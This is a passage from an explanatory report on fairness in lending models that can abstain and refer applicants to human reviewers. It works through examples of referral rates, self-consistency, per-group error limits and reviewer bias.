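| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy when the system decides every case | 85% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Cases decided when it can refuse | 720 | 52 | 772 |
| Accuracy on those cases | 93.8% | 57.7% | 91.3% |

Refusal raises overall accuracy by almost nine points, but the community gets more referrals and slightly worse automatic decisions. A lender that looked only at the last column would miss this.

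The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) highlights the most useful warning sign from the study by Jones and colleagues, which is accuracy before any refusals. If it differs a lot between groups, refusal is likely to widen the gap. Jones and colleagues got better results from models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, using a method that focuses on the group with the worst errors. That method may work less well in credit, where Blattner and Nelson found that reweighting the training data barely helped. Jones and colleagues also measured only accuracy, and left the cost of abstaining and unequal referral rates to later research.

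### Denials that depend on the training sample

One fairness argument on the other side is that a denial is close to arbitrary if the same scorecard, trained on a slightly different sample of past loans, would have approved the applicant.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures this with "self-consistency", roughly the chance that two retrained models would make the same decision about a person. If 70 of 100 models approve an applicant and 30 deny him, two models picked at random agree 58% of the time, not much better than the roughly 50% from an even split. The paper's algorithm combines the models' decisions and abstains when agreement is too low.

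Unlike the earlier check on how widely retrained models' estimates vary, self-consistency also depends on the cutoff. The 20 estimates for the woman with the stranger's late payment ran from 10% to 14%, so all 20 models approve her at a cutoff of 14.3% but split at a cutoff of 12%. Self-consistency therefore flags people near the cutoff as well as people for whom the model has little information.

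Cooper and colleagues found that yes-or-no predictions on most standard fairness benchmarks are close to fair once the arbitrariness is taken into account, even without a fairness method. A gap between groups in one trained model may therefore be partly an accident of its training sample. This strengthens the case for refusal, because a forced-response lender relies on one model and denies some applicants because of such accidents.

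Models can agree with one another and still be wrong, though. The researchers also released software that makes federal mortgage data easier to use for this kind of work, but those data record what lenders decided, not who repaid. A hundred models trained on them could agree perfectly because they had all learned the same unfair pattern. In the card example above, retrained models would probably agree about the small community too, so a self-consistency check would miss the confident errors.

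### Equal error rates and unequal waits

A lender can instead set a limit on errors for each group and leave enough cases undecided to stay within it. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (Rava, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does this with the "false selection rate", the expected share of wrong decisions among those the system makes. The conformal method described earlier limits the share of defaulters who get approved, but this method can limit the share of approved borrowers who default, which is closer to what a lender wants to know.

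Suppose a lender wants at most 5% of its automatic approvals to default, and approves everyone whose predicted risk is below a single cutoff. It approves 600 people with long credit histories, of whom 24 default (4%), and 100 with short histories, of whom 11 default (11%). Overall, 35 of 700 default (5%), which meets the limit, but the default rate among people with short histories is more than twice the limit.

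The method gives each applicant an "R-value", roughly the lowest error limit at which the system would approve him and everyone safer in his group. With a 5% limit, it approves anyone whose R-value is 5% or less. In the second group, that might be the 40 safest applicants, two of whom default. The other 60 are left undecided, and 51 of them are good borrowers.

Rava and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants in Florida, with a target of 25% of reoffending predictions being wrong. An ordinary threshold came close to the target overall but missed it substantially for individual racial groups, while their method held each group to it. Like the conformal guarantee, its guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but it requires past outcomes that are representative of new applicants.

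The method also requires data on each person's group. As Blattner and Nelson note, US law forbids lenders to use race in building credit risk models, so separate cutoffs by race would presumably be illegal. A lender could more plausibly group applicants by length of credit history. Either way, the method equalises error rates across groups but not how often applicants have to wait for a decision, and keeping errors low in the group with the least informative files means referring more of its applicants.

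### From the model's bias to the reviewer's

Once the system refers a case, any unfairness depends on the reviewer. Madras and colleagues warned about biased reviewers, but the August 2026 experiments by Pesenti and colleagues suggest that an unprejudiced reviewer can also do worse when the model sends her too many cases of one kind.

Apart from the X-ray test described earlier, the system was also tested with one class made artificially rare in the training data, to see which cases it deferred. With galaxy images, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% under two of the three methods. It rose to only 67% under the third, which also estimates how likely the human is to be wrong.

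These classes were kinds of image, not groups of people, so the experiments don't show that systems defer minority applicants more often. The human bias in them was also unrelated to race, but it could make unequal referral more harmful. In the earlier table, the lender refers 176 good borrowers with long histories and 616 with short ones. If a lopsided queue lowers the share of good borrowers whom reviewers approve from 80% to 70%, they would turn down about 18 more good borrowers with long histories and about 62 more with short ones, even though they treat both groups the same.

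Requests for documents can be unequal in the same way. Morla and colleagues propose giving an AI agent files that are identical except for the applicant's name, then measuring how much the rate at which it asks for more information varies between groups. A lender could track its own requests like this, but it should allow for chance. Random noise alone typically makes the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups about 2.25 times as large as the gap between two groups. Morla and colleagues say they failed to allow for this in their first draft.

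### Does refusal protect underserved borrowers or burden them?

The argument for refusal is that a referred applicant might have been arbitrarily denied if the model had been forced to decide. But the same lender may also be making her wait while applicants from other groups get an instant answer, which is the argument against refusal.

Which matters more depends first on what the lender would have done if forced to decide. For example, with the forced cutoff of 14.3%, it would have immediately approved all 700 applicants with short histories and an estimated risk of 12%, including 616 good borrowers. If it instead refers them to reviewers who approve 80% of the good borrowers, only 493 good borrowers get loans. The other 123 miss out, and all 700 applicants have to wait for a decision.

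Suppose the same 700 people have an estimated risk of 16%. Forced response would deny them all, including 588 good borrowers, while review would approve 470 of those borrowers. The lender profits from referral in both cases, so it can't tell from its accounts which policy harms this group and which helps it.

The comparison also depends on how many applicants stay for the review and whether the reviewer learns anything new. An applicant with no credit score gains from referral if the lender would otherwise deny her and the underwriter asks for rent records, but not if the lender's rules require a score. Removing review does not guarantee equal benefits either, since lending to White borrowers grew far more than lending to Black borrowers after the FHA's 2016 change.

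A lender could find out whether referral helps its own applicants with short credit histories by randomly assigning applicants to forced response or referral, as described earlier, and counting repaid loans separately for people with short and long histories. If referral produced more repaid loans per applicant among people with short histories, it would have helped that group, even if its members waited more often than other applicants. The count would still understate the benefit, because Blattner and Nelson point out that unequal access to credit today becomes unequal credit data later, and each good borrower approved now has a fuller file the next time she applies.
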